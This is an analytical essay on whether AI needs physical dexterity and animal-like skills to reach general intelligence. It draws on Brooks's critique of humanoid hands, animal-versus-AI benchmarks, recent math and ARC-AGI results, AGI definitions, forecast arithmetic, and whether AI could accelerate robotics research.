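In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks criticises companies that try to teach humanoid robots to use their hands mainly by training them on videos of people at work. The companies hope to repeat the success of machine learning with speech, images and text. Brooks argues that engineers first put those kinds of data into a suitable form, for example by splitting sound into frequency bands. They could do this because people had spent a long time developing ways to record and transmit sounds, pictures and writing. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

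People rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled to turn it round, and took four times as long. Video would show a robot how her fingers moved but not what she felt. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

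The experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer. But the woman still lit the match using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand, so fingertip sensation wasn't strictly necessary. A robot that took half a minute to light each match would be useless in a factory but might be acceptable in a home. Brooks also cited a list of household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson to show how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence soon reported success in about half of its attempts at these challenges, though not with humanlike hands.

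Other people in the industry expect much faster progress. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

Even if Brooks is right about hands, his essay doesn't show that general intelligence is equally far off. He acknowledges that language models became good at language without any experience of the world, which almost everyone had thought they would need. This is evidence against the premise that reasoning must be built on physical skill, and Brooks is one of that premise's best-known defenders.

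### What robots could do unaided by late 2026

According to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, household robots were still mostly vacuum cleaners, which bump into furniture and regularly need human help. More general robots could complete some practised tasks, such as stacking bowls or using a key, in about half of their attempts. No robot could do a household's ordinary chores unsupervised. Most humanoids were still learning in simulators or with people guiding their movements. Driving was further along. Driverless taxis already carried passengers in some cities, though self-driving cars still failed in unusual situations.

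Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) explains that drug companies in the 1990s were already screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day with laboratory robots that repeated fixed steps. These systems fail when a cap sticks or a tube is out of place. Only a few hundred of an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument have automated versions, and these are expensive. An automated centrifuge costs $80,000, compared with $2,000 for a normal one.

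The company Medra wants general-purpose robot arms to use the cheaper instruments instead. Its chief executive, Michelle Lee, expects people to train these robots much as they would a new research assistant. She told Nautilus that the company would switch to humanoids in three years, but accepted that full human dexterity was five to ten years away. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called her plan science fiction and said the field was "not even close" to human dexterity.

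Some laboratory skills are also hard to teach because the people who have them can't explain them. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard, has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of hundreds of mice. She told Nautilus that every mouse's skull is slightly different and that sometimes a surgeon just sees that the lens should go further to one side. Better motors would give a robot steady hands, but it would also need this kind of judgement.

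### Giving animals, children and machines the same task

Comparing a machine with a cat, or asking whether it can make an omelette, tests its hardware as well as its intelligence. Researchers can separate the two by giving an animal or a child the same simulated task as a machine. The Animal-AI environment, for example, is a virtual arena with food, walls and ramps, and its tasks come from experiments on animal cognition.

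*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI systems and with the two best entries from a 2019 competition. The children and the AI systems did about equally well at basic navigation, but the AI systems did much worse when they had to take a detour, work out where food must be by ruling out other places, or remember that a hidden object still existed. Both groups did badly at using tools. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf et al., 2024) had language models control a character in the same environment, and children still did better than the models.

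These failures are more informative than a robot's failure to make an omelette, because weak motors or poor touch sensing can't explain them. They support the idea that AI systems lacked some of the physical common sense that children have. But the 2019 systems had learned only from practice in simulated worlds, and the 2024 language models are several generations old, so neither result shows how far a leading model of late 2026 would fall short.

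*Mouse vs. AI*, a competition launched in 2025, compares the robustness of AI agents and mice. Both move through a virtual landscape towards a visible target, and the organisers then change how the scene looks. The agents have not trained on these changes, so their scores measure how well they perform under new conditions. The organisers also recorded more than 19,000 neurons in the mice's visual areas, so that entrants can check whether an agent that copes as well as a mouse also processes images like one.

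Doing well on such a test would show only that a machine has one skill an animal has, learned under conditions the experimenters chose. The honeybee comparison had the same limitation. A mouse that finds a target in a virtual landscape can also feed itself, raise its young and avoid cats, and no shared test covers all of these abilities.

### Abstract work without animal skills

Machines that are clumsier than a cat can now do advanced mathematics, which we wouldn't expect if matching animals were most of the work. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems maintained by Epoch AI, the best AI score in July 2025 was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version with 43 problems, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by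 an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but the company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the unchecked ones could contain errors.

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a program can often check a proof and reward the model for a correct one. Learning an unfamiliar task is closer to what animals do. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small interactive games whose rules a player has to discover, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test was released in March 2026 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, under standard conditions. The games are not physically difficult, so the gain is evidence that a machine can get better at learning new tasks without a body.

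Results in AI research are more mixed. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the studies rejected both of the agents' results.

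Zador and colleagues expected AI to reach human-level reasoning only after it had mastered animal skills. In mathematics, engineers have achieved much of that reasoning first, with help from text written by people who had bodies. Defenders of the embodied view can still attribute AI's remaining weaknesses in open-ended research to a lack of direct experience. They may be right, but the cause could equally be limited memory or poor judgement about which results are worth having, and a robot body would not obviously fix either.

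### Definitions and forecasts

Part of the disagreement is about what general intelligence means. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher who contributed to the earlier *NeuroAI and Beyond* report, argues that the term AGI has changed meaning. In the 2000s it meant a machine that could learn new tasks and adapt as people do, but by the 2020s it meant a system that could do most economically valuable work. He wants to retire the term. He expects the first humanlike systems by the mid-2030s and thinks they will need continual learning and some form of body.

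*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* sorts definitions by whether the machine must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The table uses several of its examples and adds two definitions that forecasters use, one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and one from FutureSearch, which tracks how researchers' predictions change.

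| Definition or test | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | No |
| FutureSearch: can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people | No |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: can do nearly any cognitive task that people can | Apparently not |
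| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Depends on how much of that work is physical |
| François Chollet, AI researcher: learns new skills efficiently | Only as one kind of skill |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple: makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes |

A machine that can't make coffee fails Wozniak's test for AGI. Under the first three definitions, its clumsiness matters only if it comes from a weakness that also affects office work.

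Forecasts show how much the choice can matter. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80 percent chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecasts are a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 percent by those years, though medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

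These figures cover non-physical work only. If the definition also required robots to match people, the probability by any date would be

P(non-physical work) × P(physical work, given non-physical work).

Suppose someone accepts the experts' 40 percent probability that AI will match people at non-physical work by 2050, and thinks that if it does, there is an even chance that robots will match people at physical work by then too. The probability of both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent. The experts' forecast for non-physical work alone reaches 20 percent in 2039, so including physical work would delay this person's forecast by about eleven years. If the second probability were 90 percent, the combined probability would be 36 percent and the delay would be small.

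In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated that a "weakly general" AI system would arrive in August 2028 and a fuller version, which includes robotic abilities, in October 2032. Robotics can't account for the whole four-year difference, because the fuller version must also meet other, harder requirements, such as a stricter conversation test. The 2032 date is still 18 years earlier than the experts' median for non-physical work alone. Who makes the forecast and how demanding their definition is evidently matter more than whether physical work counts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

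### Whether AI could solve robotics

The delay from physical work might be short if AI systems take over robotics research. The argument goes like this:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the thinking involved in research.
2. Companies run very many copies of them on robotics.
3. Thinking is the main thing that holds robotics back.
4. Robots therefore catch up with people soon after AI does the same in non-physical work.

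The third step is the doubtful one, though some evidence supports it. Motors and materials already outperform muscle and bone on many measures, engineers have trained good walking and drone-racing controllers in simulation, and language models can write programs that balance a robot they can't balance by controlling it directly.

But part of the work has to happen in the physical world, where a faster thinker still has to wait. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the project takes

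(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

of its original time. The table applies this to a project that would otherwise take ten years, the least that Brooks expects for useful humanoid hands.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

Nobody has measured this share well for robotics. Simulation increases it by turning physical experiments into computing. But a simulator of hands needs accurate data about friction, pressure and slipping, and Brooks argues that nobody collects enough of it.

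Large numbers of robots could gather these data quickly. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 17,500 waking hours by the age of four, and a thousand robots could collect as many in less than a day. *NeuroAI and Beyond* predicts fleets of robots that share what they learn within five to ten years. But these robots would first need working hands. According to Brooks, no one has yet made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use, and most robots still grip with two parallel jaws or suction cups. AI could help to design better fingers, but people would still have to go through repeated rounds of building them and testing them until they wear out.

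Until robots improve, an AI system that needs hands could direct people who have them. That would be enough for many experiments, since laboratories already employ people to carry out procedures that someone else designed. But using an AI system to direct the work would not make the procedures much faster. A system that can do a year's reasoning in an afternoon would still have to wait for someone to fit a mouse's head into a frame, which can take a beginner 30 minutes.
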